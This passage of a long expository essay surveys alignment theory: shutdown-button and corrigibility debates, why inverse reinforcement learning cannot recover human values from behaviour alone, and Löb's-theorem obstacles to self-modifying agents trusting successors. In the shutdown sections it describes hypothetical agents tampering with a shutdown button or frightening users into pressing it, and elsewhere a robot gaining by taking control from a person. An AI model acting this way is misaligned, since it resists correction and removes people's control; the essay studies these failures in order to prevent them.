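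The button gets pressed just as often as before, but in 60 of the 100 runs the agent reverses what people would have done. When one reader asked why this matters if the total stays the same, another answered that the point of a button is to let people choose when to press it.

In the comments, Petersen claimed that revealed preferences are immune to trammelling. Wentworth was still unsure and suggested working through what the agent would do in a case like this one.

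On its own, Petersen's rule forbids the agent to leave the button alone if it gives up nothing by making the trade. Petersen represents the agent by a set of utility functions, one for each way of filling in its missing preferences, and the agent prefers one plan to another when every function ranks it higher. Every function ranks A+ above A, so every function ranks the second set of results higher. The rule forbids the agent to pass up a gain like that.

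Thornley's reply, also in the comments, assumes that tampering always has some downside for the agent, which would make the cases of B slightly worse. Under a utility function that gives enough weight to B, the trade would then be a loss, so the agent could leave the button alone. The commenter who supplied the numbers pointed out that this permits the agent to do so but doesn't require it. They also doubted the assumption, since an agent could tamper using computing time that its operators leave idle.

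By the third test, Petersen's theorems answer the complaint that agents with gaps throw away gains, but not the question about shutdown. Both sides accept Wentworth's question as the one to settle, which is unusual in disputes about reformulations.

### Who may say what the problem was?

In a later discussion, another commenter recalled that the shutdown problem was meant to show that a preference which is easy to describe in words can be very hard to write down in a formal theory of agents. The commenter said it was never meant to be even a practical part of making AI safe. On this reading, writing the preference down formally would fully solve the problem, even if nobody could train an agent to have it. Thornley, however, calls the problem "an AI engineering puzzle" in the subtitle of the 2024 paper.

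Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2015 paper with two others, have since said that they wish they had called the problem something like "the preference-learning problem". They explain this in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted an agent that would let people's answers change its preferences, with the button supplying a single yes or no. Such an agent shouldn't remove the machinery that lets people change it, or manipulate them into giving it preferences that are easy to satisfy. It also shouldn't predict its final preferences and then ignore people who say that the learning has gone wrong.

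Their account partly supports the commenter. They compare their utility functions to the perfectly smooth slopes in physics exercises, and don't expect real AI systems to have them in a form programmers can edit. But they hoped a solution would be of practical use by giving developers something to aim for in training.

Soares and Yudkowsky are best placed to know what they meant, though what they wrote in 2015 is better evidence of it than what they remember ten years later. But they have no special authority over what other people should worry about. A company that runs coding agents may need just a working shutdown button, and would be wrong only if it claimed to have solved Soares and Yudkowsky's problem.

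A critic can also add demands after seeing a reply. The warning about an agent that predicts its final preferences isn't among the five requirements of 2015, so it would be unfair to fault a reply to those requirements for not addressing it. Soares and Yudkowsky have some excuse, since the 2015 paper did present the button as a model of correction in general. It helps to date each demand. Failing to meet a demand that is older than the reply counts against the reply, but a newer demand is better treated as a new problem, which may well be the more important one.

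### Mistakes, shared assumptions and silence

Critics can be wrong about their own objection. Wentworth and Lorell's argument depended on a particular rule for choosing. When Thornley and Petersen pointed this out, Wentworth replied that a different rule isn't automatically enough to solve the problem, but didn't defend the original rule as the only one. That reply is a weaker claim than the original argument. Anyone who rejected incomplete preferences in early 2023 because respected critics did would have relied on an argument with a gap.

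Agreement can be misleading too. Petersen and Wentworth agree that the behaviour they want implies a gap in the agent's preferences, but this follows only if the agent cares only about results. Suppose it scores A at 5, A+ at 6 and B at 5.5, and loses 100 points whenever it tampers with the button. It will accept a small loss to get from A to A+ by ordinary means, but it will never accept a loss to change whether someone presses the button. Its preferences are still complete, because every history, including what the agent did, has a score.

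*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover actions as well as states of the world, and suggests that many people in AI safety overlook this. Thornley did consider agents that dislike tampering in itself, but doubted that training could reliably produce them.

These critics pay less attention to other assumptions. Thorstad notes that philosophers and economists have challenged several of Thornley's conditions, including transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. Wentworth mentions dropping transitivity only in a footnote. In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), which reprints parts of the book's supplement, Jan Kulveit objects to the whole framework. He argues that assuming the standard axioms can make a toy problem unsolvable for reasons that have little to do with real agents.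 If so, Petersen and Wentworth could agree completely about the shutdown problem and still both be studying the wrong problem.

Critics often don't respond at all. Max Harms has proposed building an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. Asked why the work had drawn so little reaction, Harms guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky had been very busy with their book and hadn't found the arguments compelling enough to change their minds. Only the second explanation is some evidence against the proposal, and it is weak evidence if the critics give no reasons. An outsider also can't tell how much of the silence comes from each.

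Another participant described a way to switch an agent from one goal to another at any moment without giving it a reason to interfere. It turned out to be close to a method that Stuart Armstrong had proposed years earlier, with a known repair. The participant thinks it fully solves the narrow problem of the button, and wondered why Soares, who took part in the earlier discussions, still treats that problem as open. The supplement says that some clever ideas amount to making the agent believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an agent would frighten its users into pressing the button whenever it had a setback, because that policy would let it believe that setbacks couldn't happen. But the supplement doesn't identify these ideas, so it's unclear whether this answers the participant.

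When a critic is silent, a reader can still compare the proposal with what the critic has published. Soares and Yudkowsky say that the agent should preserve the code that switches its goals and put the same button in any agent it builds, and a reader can check whether a proposal ensures both. It also makes sense to wait before concluding much from silence. Wentworth took a couple of months to work through Petersen's article, and the two found their shared question only after that.

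## The tests applied to learning human values from behaviour

An agent that is meant to give people what they want must first learn their goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine the goal. Researchers have responded by adding assumptions by hand, learning people's biases from tasks with known goals, using other evidence such as speech, and trying to learn something less than people's ultimate values.

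Someone with this worry might write down the purpose as "A machine should give people what they want, even where they are bad at getting it." Two cases would count as failures. In the first, a person always picks tea over coffee. A machine watches her, concludes that she wants coffee but is very bad at getting it, and brings her coffee from then on.

The second comes from Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes too late because she underestimated the time it would take. A machine that instead assumes she overvalues the short term might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

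### Five explanations of a cup of tea

In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into behaviour, *p*(*R*). The reward function gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.

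Suppose tea is really worth 1 to the tea drinker and coffee −1. All five of these pairs predict that she always picks tea:

| Pair | Planner | Tea | Coffee | What a machine serving this reward brings | Her loss per cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Picks what is best for her | 1 | −1 | Tea | 0 |
| Indifferent | Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either | 0 or 2 |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | 0 |
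| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee | 2 |
| Sign-reversed | Picks what is worst for her | −1 | 1 | Coffee | 2 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Anyone can build them mechanically from the behaviour. Under the indifferent pair, she acts from habit and has no goal. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so nothing she does is a mistake. This is harmless in the tea example, but in the student's case it means that the student wanted to miss the deadline. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed, and the last row is the true pair with both signs reversed.

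A machine that optimises the reversed reward gives her −1 instead of 1 with every cup. She loses 2 each time, the most anyone can lose when rewards run from −1 to 1.

A machine that refuses to choose between the pairs can't promise to do well either. If it tosses a coin for each cup, she loses 1 on average, whichever drink she wants. That is half the maximum, and Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. For every policy π,

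max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)

where Reg, the regret, is the gap between the best result possible under *R* and the result of the policy.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, and observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes most other ambiguities. But no number of environments can rule out the reversed pair, because a planner that always does the worst thing for −*R* always does the best thing for *R*.

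### Two minus signs

When several theories fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running the planner on the reward in the simplest pair that fits gives the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. The reversed pair is the true pair with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the true pair. The proof covers only "reasonable" programming languages, in which steps like adding a minus sign take little code, because one could invent a language in which the true pair is very short. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help identify the true pair.

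They also conjecture that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record the strength of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the true pair has to record its strength for each.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The true pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way of producing the behaviour. One can also make the same argument about physics, by moving the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leaving the laws empty, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

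But the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, because it practically ties with the true pair even if the true pair is the simplest of all. The tie doesn't matter for prediction, since both pairs predict tea, but it does matter for a machine that discards the planner and acts on the reward. Armstrong draws this distinction in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, where he says that the best way of looking at people to predict them isn't the best way to find out what they want.

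### Assuming that people lean towards what they want

The usual assumption added by hand is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but not always. For the tea drinker, it gives

odds of picking tea = exp(β × (*r*_tea − *r*_coffee))

where *r* is the reward and β measures how rational she is. An observer who counts her choices can turn this round:

*r*_tea − *r*_coffee = ln(odds) / β

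If she picks tea 88% of the time, the odds are about 7.4 to 1. With β = 1, tea is worth 2 more than coffee. With β = 2, it is worth 1 more, and the machine still brings tea. With β = −1, it is worth 2 less, which is the reversed pair. The stipulation that β is positive excludes that pair, and no number of observed choices could have established that β is positive.

The model therefore handles the tea case correctly, but not the student's, because it can explain her lateness only as random noise. As Shah and colleagues point out, it can't distinguish someone who underestimated the time needed from someone who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

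Most recent theory starts from an assumption of this kind and derives what follows. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), once the choice model is fixed, behaviour determines the reward up to a "potential", a bonus for entering a situation that is in effect cancelled on leaving it. In the tea case, the observer learns that tea beats coffee by 2, but not whether the two are worth 1 and −1 or 3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless until the machine moves to a world that works differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects this field to a similar one in economics, cites a proof that watching people in sufficiently different environments makes the learned reward carry over, even if some ambiguity remains.

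*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows people to be slightly mistaken about their objective, as long as some nearby reward explains what they do. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the person's own skill. Requiring a nearby reward helps to exclude the reversed one, which is about as far from the true reward as possible. The framework also excludes the original tea drinker, because if she never picks coffee, there is no noise to show how much she prefers tea.

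These results depend on having the right choice model. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to tea being worth 2 more or 2 less than coffee, and then observes a person absent-mindedly take one coffee. If the machine sets β, the assumed level of rationality, to 1, that choice moves the odds to 7 to 1 in favour of coffee; if it sets β to 3, the odds become 403 to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found in simulations and a user study that overestimating people's rationality can do serious damage, and that fitting β to data helps even when people have systematic biases.

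Other errors are worse because they can change the sign of an inferred value. Suppose the tea drinker enjoys walking to a shop, and the walk is worth 0.5 to her. At the shop she can buy a voucher that pays 100 tomorrow. Her discount factor is 0.90, so the voucher is worth 90 to her today, and with the walk she will pay up to 90.5. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.91 expects her to pay up to 91 for the voucher alone, and concludes that the walk is worth −0.5 to her.

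Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors each standard model tolerates. A wrong value of β leaves the ranking of policies intact, provided the observer has enough data. But for a wide class of models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human choice, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The software may not warn the user that the model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if people don't decide as the model assumes, there is still a well-defined answer, but it may not be their actual reward.

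Some researchers are weakening the assumption of noisy rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still finding out what is good for her, and so may order a lot of coffee at first. It still assumes that she is getting better at choosing what she wants, and that assumption excludes the reversed pair. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) deals with another unknown, what the agent believes about the world. The tea drinker might reach for the teapot because she believes it has coffee in it.

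Armstrong accepts that the values inferred depend on the assumptions. In *Normative assumptions*, a 2017 post, he writes that the assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward, not a means of discovering it. Read strictly, this changes the problem from finding a hidden fact to choosing a good definition. The change matters little for the purpose stated above, because the tea drinker cares whether the machine brings tea, and she would probably accept "people mostly lean towards what they want" as part of what it means to want something.

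### Learning the planner where the goals are known

Fitting β requires some cases where we already know what people wanted. Shah and colleagues extended this idea from one number to the whole planner. If we tell a machine that someone wants to win at chess and show it their good moves, it can infer that their planner seeks rewards rather than avoids them. It can then use the same planner to interpret behaviour whose goal we haven't given it.

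The tests simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One kind was perfectly rational. Others were short-sighted, too confident, too cautious, or easily tempted by a small reward on the way to a large one, and each kind also had a noisy version. One program used 7,000 examples with known goals to train a neural network to plan as the person did, then inferred the goals in another 1,000. A second program had no examples with known goals. It started from a network trained to imitate a rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. A third did the same without that starting point. For comparison, a fourth used an exact planning algorithm and assumed people were close to rational.

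| Program | Reward achieved, perfectly rational person | Reward achieved, average of all twelve | Moves predicted, perfectly rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known goals | 86.9% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Starts near rational | 88.5% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| No starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 71.9% | 25.7% |

(The rewards are percentages of the most that anyone could get. Several moves are often equally good, which keeps the predictions from being very accurate.)

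How well a program predicts people's behaviour is no guide to how well it learns their reward. The program with no starting point predicted people's moves best but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Its score was 2.6% for all twelve kinds of people, which suggests that its planner accounted for all the behaviour and left nothing for the reward to explain, much as in the indifferent pair. The exact planner predicted worst but, for a rational person, recovered the goal almost perfectly.

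Both successful programs exclude the reversed pair. The second does so by assuming that people are close to rational. The first uses data, but it also has to assume that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. Without that assumption, someone could be rational in 7,000 tasks and do the opposite of what she wants in the next one. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, since people may well have different biases in different areas. It could help the student if the machine had data on other jobs that she underestimated and whose goals were known.

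They concluded that the benefit of learning biases was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their figures are more favourable to learning biases. For the six kinds of people without noise, the exact planner averaged 96% and the program with known goals 87%. For the six noisy kinds, the averages were 48% and 92%. The loss also depended on the neural planners of 2019, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

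The known goals are a more lasting difficulty because somebody has to supply them. Even an ordinary judgement that a person is trying to win at chess is already a normative assumption of the kind the theorem requires. But people agree on such judgements much more easily than on a theory of human error, so this reply does reduce the remaining problem.

### Asking her

The theorem still applies if the machine asks the tea drinker what she likes, because her answer is also behaviour. On the reversed reading, she wants coffee and wants to tell people so, but fails both to choose it and to say that she wants it.

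*Normative assumptions* therefore adds a rule that people's expressions of regret are mostly truthful. In Armstrong's example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She is happy with the sword and complains about the iPhone, so the rule implies that she prefers the sword. But the rule still allows one strange reading, in which she wants the sword and also wants to lie about it, but keeps failing. A machine that interpreted the tea drinker this way would bring her tea and also help her pretend to hate it.

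To exclude this reading too, the machine can watch whether people try to get the things they claim to want. If they repeatedly do, readings in which they are rational about some things and perverse about others become longer than the plain one, so preferring simpler readings now helps. But people also praise presents to avoid hurting a relative, so the machine needs to know when they are sincere. Armstrong admits that once the rule depends on context in a complicated way, the old difficulty of separating values from biases returns. A sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, considers using everything people say about their values, but notes that they sometimes lie or leave things out. One commenter on the first post imagined a person who regrets every choice, so their regret would carry no information.

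Evidence can also come from inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls against Bob rather than folding. Her call fits two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and think that her cards are probably better, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and think from his confident manner that he has the better cards. If Alice were a program, one could read its code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are good or when they are bad. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what the parts of her brain represent, so looking inside her head relocates the difficulty.

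### Christiano's lookup table

In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the more general charge that the difficulty had only been moved elsewhere. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then trying to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thought even this easy version of the problem was wide open.

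Christiano argues that to do better than people, a machine must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. A more accurate model of behaviour doesn't identify the mistakes, since a perfect one would only copy what people do. Everything the machine does differently comes from its model of their errors, so, he writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." He doubts that writing down how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

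Excluding the reversed pair requires much less than that, only the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want. All the replies so far include a similar assumption. Christiano's objection concerns the pairs that remain. The student may have misjudged the time, enjoyed the late nights, or cared less about the deadline than she claimed. These explanations are all compatible with her being fairly good at getting what she wants, but they call for different kinds of help.

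So the charge is right about the student and mostly wrong about the tea drinker. Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city. The recent identifiability results fit that view. They show what follows once someone has supplied a nearly correct error model, and Skalse and Abate show how close to correct it has to be.

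An error model also creates a new danger, because a machine can use it to decide which of a person's choices to overrule. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences would gain by taking control away from her. This is the problem of fully updated deference again, and a better error model strengthens the robot's motive to take control.

### Imitation and instructions

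The remaining reply is to stop trying to learn people's ultimate values. A machine that only imitates the tea drinker uses the planner and the reward together, so it picks tea even if it has learned the reversed pair, because the two minus signs cancel. Imitation can therefore succeed without ruling out the reversed pair. Skalse and Abate make the general point that, for imitation, the inferred preferences needn't be the person's real ones.

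*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) openly makes a similar change. When several players affect one another, an observer sometimes cannot recover the exact reward, so the goal becomes finding a reward that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour. In some games even that is impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

A machine that imitates a person does no better than that person, so one that imitates the student also misses the deadline. Imitation is a genuine escape if the purpose is only to keep machines from working against people. But the purpose written down at the start includes helping people who are bad at getting what they want, so for that purpose imitation is a change of subject.

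Following instructions lies in between. If the tea drinker asks for tea, the machine brings it, assuming that her words have their usual meanings and that she isn't trying to say the opposite of what she wants. It needs these assumptions for only one request at a time, and it can make the tea much better than she could. But Yampolskiy (2020) rejects exact obedience as a form of control in *On Controllability of AI*, because orders can conflict, language is ambiguous, and a machine may carry out an order in a way that nobody wanted. To avoid these problems, a machine needs some idea of what people would mind, so part of the original problem comes back, though that part is smaller for making tea than for running a company.

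The student example shows another limit. Suppose she tells the machine to start reminding her two weeks before the deadline. If the machine obeys, she is late again. A machine that reminds her earlier is using a theory of her mistakes to correct her instruction.

### If there is no reward to find

Some critics reject the original problem along with the replies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that people even approximately maximise expected utility, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences are an adequate account of their values. People have limited time to think, hold values they can't weigh against each other, and often construct a preference only when someone asks for one. Christiano also suspected that progress in cognitive science might show that the question wasn't well defined.

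*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further, arguing that people mostly complete patterns learned from their society, and that acting rationally is one of those patterns. On this view, the tea drinker has tea at four o'clock because that is what someone like her does then. The paper appeals to Occam's razor, since this explanation needs no built-in drive to maximise and no utility function for each context.

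This comes close to the indifferent pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann treat as an obvious failure. If it is true of people, then a machine that infers a reward of zero hasn't made a mistake, and the theorem is about a quantity that doesn't exist. But the concern that motivated the theorem remains, because the woman who always had tea now gets coffee every afternoon and can still complain about it.

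## The tests applied to agents that must trust their successors

An agent that can rewrite its own software or build its own replacement has to decide which changes to accept. Suppose a program now controls the reservoir's gate and takes an action only if it can prove that the village will stay dry. It has designed a replacement that follows the same rule but finds proofs a thousand times faster. A storm is coming, and the old program is too slow to handle it.

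The purpose might be "An agent that changes itself should accept good changes and reject bad ones, however many it makes." The program would fail if it refused the replacement and the village flooded while the program was still looking for a proof. It would also fail if it installed anything that claimed to work from proofs, and a replacement with a faulty proof system flooded the village.

In a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares consider agents that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence, and discuss how the first agent could reason reliably about its future versions. It can't simply predict what they will do, because an agent that could would already be as capable as they are. Kumar (2017) points out that one can reason only abstractly about a more powerful reasoner. Demski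 and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with turning this into a requirement, the Vingean Principle, under which a result about trust must allow for an agent that can't tell in advance what its successor will do.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". One can code proofs as numbers, so □P is itself a statement of arithmetic, and T can reason about it. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is:

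*If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.*

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, it follows that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, "If T proves this sentence, then P." *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the full proof, which starts by assuming that T proves □P → P.

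1. By the definition of S, T proves S → (□S → P).
2. T can reason about its own proofs, so it also proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. If T proves a sentence, one can check the proof mechanically, and T can prove that the check succeeds. So T proves □S → □□S.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves □S → □P.
5. By the supposition, T proves □P → P, so it proves □S → P.
6. That is exactly what S states, so T proves S.
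7. Since T proves S, it also proves □S.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves P.

### Why the program can't approve its equal

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most straightforward way of building such agents.

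Let Safe(*b*) mean "if the gate's controller does *b*, the village stays dry". The old program does *b* only if T proves Safe(*b*). Installing the replacement is also an action, so the old program needs a proof that installing it is safe.

The program can read the replacement's code. From the code, it can prove that the replacement will do *b* only if T proves Safe(*b*):

replacement does *b* → □Safe(*b*)

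But it needs to prove something stronger, that whatever the replacement does is actually safe:

replacement does *b* → Safe(*b*)

The missing step is □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*), for every action *b* that the replacement might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves this step for a particular action only if it proves that the action is safe. The old program would therefore have to check the replacement's possible actions itself. It rejects the replacement because it is too slow to do this, even though that slowness is the reason it needed a replacement.

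Its designers could not fix this by adding the missing link to T as an axiom for every action, because Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system too. That system would prove Safe(*b*) for every *b*, including opening the gate during a flood, so the program would approve the replacement and every other action.

The obstacle concerns only proofs the old program hasn't checked. If the replacement supplied a particular proof, the old program could check it line by line and allow the action.

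### A hundred levels of trust

Löb's theorem allows a system to trust a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with extra axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ trust T₁ in the same way, and so on up to T₁₀₀. A program that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a replacement that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 rewrites, the program uses T₀ and can't approve another replacement of this kind, however good the replacement is.

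But the number 100 is arbitrary. If T₀ proves only truths, then every later level does too, so adding levels adds no real risk. A program that started with a trillion levels and rewrote itself every second would take about 32,000 years to run out. It would lose very little as it moved down the levels, because even T₀ contains all of ordinary arithmetic and is strong enough for most engineering. A finite chain would satisfy most villagers, but it strictly fails the written purpose, which included the words "however many it makes".

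The chain's main drawback is its narrow scope. Kumar notes that agents may need to rely on their peers as well as their successors. If two dams on the same river have controllers at levels 50 and 49, the level 50 controller can trust the other's proofs, but not the other way around. If both controllers are at the same level, neither can trust the other's proofs.

That limitation explains why some researchers were not satisfied. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but wrote that these only partly address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence". They wanted to know how an agent could have good reason to trust something that reasons as well as it does, but in a descending chain each agent trusts only something weaker. An engineer who wants the gate to keep working can accept the chain as a genuine escape, while someone who shares Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's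 puzzle can call it a change of subject.

### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described an infinite sequence of systems in which each proves that the next one is sound, meaning that everything the next one proves is true. This removes the limit on rewrites. But Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that although these systems never contradict themselves, they are unsound because they prove some false statements.

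The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a case where this could matter. A new agent takes over every day, forever, and one of them has to press a button once, on any day. At the reservoir, the button might flush silt from behind the dam. Each agent may leave the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it.

Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it, and will leave it only if it has proved that someone later will press it. Since tomorrow's agent proves only true things, today's agent concludes that someone will press the button tomorrow or later whatever it does now, so it can leave the button alone. Every later agent can reason the same way. Nobody ever presses the button, even though every day's agent has a proof that somebody will.

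The post works through a version with probabilities. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even programs that consult the oracle. Let *b*ᵢ be the oracle's probability that someone presses the button on day *i* or later. The agent on day *i* must press if *b*ᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, and may press or not if *b*ᵢ₊₁ is exactly 1.

Suppose *b*ᵢ is less than 1. Pressing on day *i* + 1 or later also counts as pressing on day *i* or later, so *b*ᵢ₊₁ must be less than 1. But then the agent on day *i* has to press, which makes *b*ᵢ equal to 1 and contradicts the assumption. So every *b*ᵢ is 1, and no agent is ever obliged to press. The oracle can assign probability 1 to someone pressing the button even if nobody does.

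In the comments, one reader traced the mistake to an induction with no base case. Each agent shows that the button is safe with the next agent if it is safe with the one after that, but the chain never reaches an agent that presses it. The reader added that this can't happen if the line of agents has to end. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) makes a similar but more general argument that definitions of AI should use only finite sets because the universe is finite. The button also gets pressed in the descending chain, on day 101 at the latest, because the agent that uses T₀ can't trust any successor to press it and so presses it itself.

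Another reader found it hard to take infinite problems seriously, since so many ways of reasoning fail on them. A participant in the discussion answered that people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. In the participant's view, a formal theory without this conclusion hasn't captured how people reason, so it is a poor basis for confidence in an AI's reasoning. This answer is fair if the goal is a theory of good reasoning, but an engineer working with a finite number of days can ignore it.

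Fallenstein's suggested repair keeps the infinite line but makes later actions matter less. If pressing the button today is worth 1 point, and each day's delay takes away a tenth of the remaining value, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the first agent presses. That discount is sensible for flushing silt, but if it applied to everything the agent cares about, all that happened from the 45th day onwards would count for less than 1% of the total value of an endless future. One participant asked whether there is any length of time after which it would be almost as good for a wonderful civilisation to die out as to go on.

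In the technical note, Fallenstein describes a different repair, found with Paul Christiano. It uses an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for some purposes. Suppose a replacement proves that the water in an exact computer model of the reservoir never rises above nine metres. If this were false, the water would pass nine metres at some definite step. The replacement's system could prove that by calculating up to that step, and would then contradict itself. So an agent that knows the system is consistent can believe the claim.

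The same argument doesn't work for "somebody will eventually press the button", because no calculation that stops on a particular day can refute it. Adding a deadline solves the problem, since if the claim is that somebody will press the button within 100 days, a calculation covering those days would expose a false proof. This repair suits an agent whose whole job is to prevent bad events or meet deadlines, which describes the reservoir quite well, but not one that has to bring something about with no deadline.

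### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that weighs probabilities needn't prove that its successor is right. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but didn't show that such agents would trust their successors.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result about such reasoning by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because one could then write "This sentence is false". Christiano and colleagues proved that a language can still contain a function P that gives the probabilities of its own sentences. P satisfies a reflection principle:

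if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

An agent with these beliefs is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, though never exactly.

The agent avoids the paradox because it doesn't know its own probabilities exactly. Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is less than 0.5." If P(G) were less than 0.5, the agent would be certain of that, so it would be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were more than 0.5, the agent would be certain of that too, so it would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5. The agent can tell that P(G) is very close to 0.5 but not which side of 0.5 it falls on, so no contradiction arises.

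This is a result about beliefs. An agent can know its own probabilities without knowing whether they are accurate, and a program choosing a replacement needs to know whether the replacement's probabilities are accurate. Even if the gate's controller knows that its replacement gives a plan a 99% chance of being safe, it still has to decide how much to trust that estimate.

Worse, the agent's beliefs about endless futures can be wrong about whether anyone ever presses the button. The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* gives a proof that coherent beliefs of this kind put all their weight on nonstandard models, which are interpretations of arithmetic with extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. In such a model, it can be true that someone presses the button on day *n* even though *n* is one of the extra numbers and the day never comes.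 According to the post on reflective oracles, Christiano's logic fails the procrastination paradox. Judged by the first test, an agent using this logic may no longer refuse its successors, but it can leave an essential job to them forever. Demski and colleagues add that the system isn't computationally feasible.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, can at least run on a computer in principle. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves these probabilities as it keeps computing. The probabilities act like market prices, and the algorithm guarantees that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

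Garrabrant and colleagues prove a form of self-trust that is closer to what a successor problem needs. Roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". Suppose the controller considers the possibility that next month it will be more than 95% confident that the dam can hold another metre of water. On that supposition, it should already be about 95% confident or more. It defers to its later judgement without a proof that the later judgement is correct.

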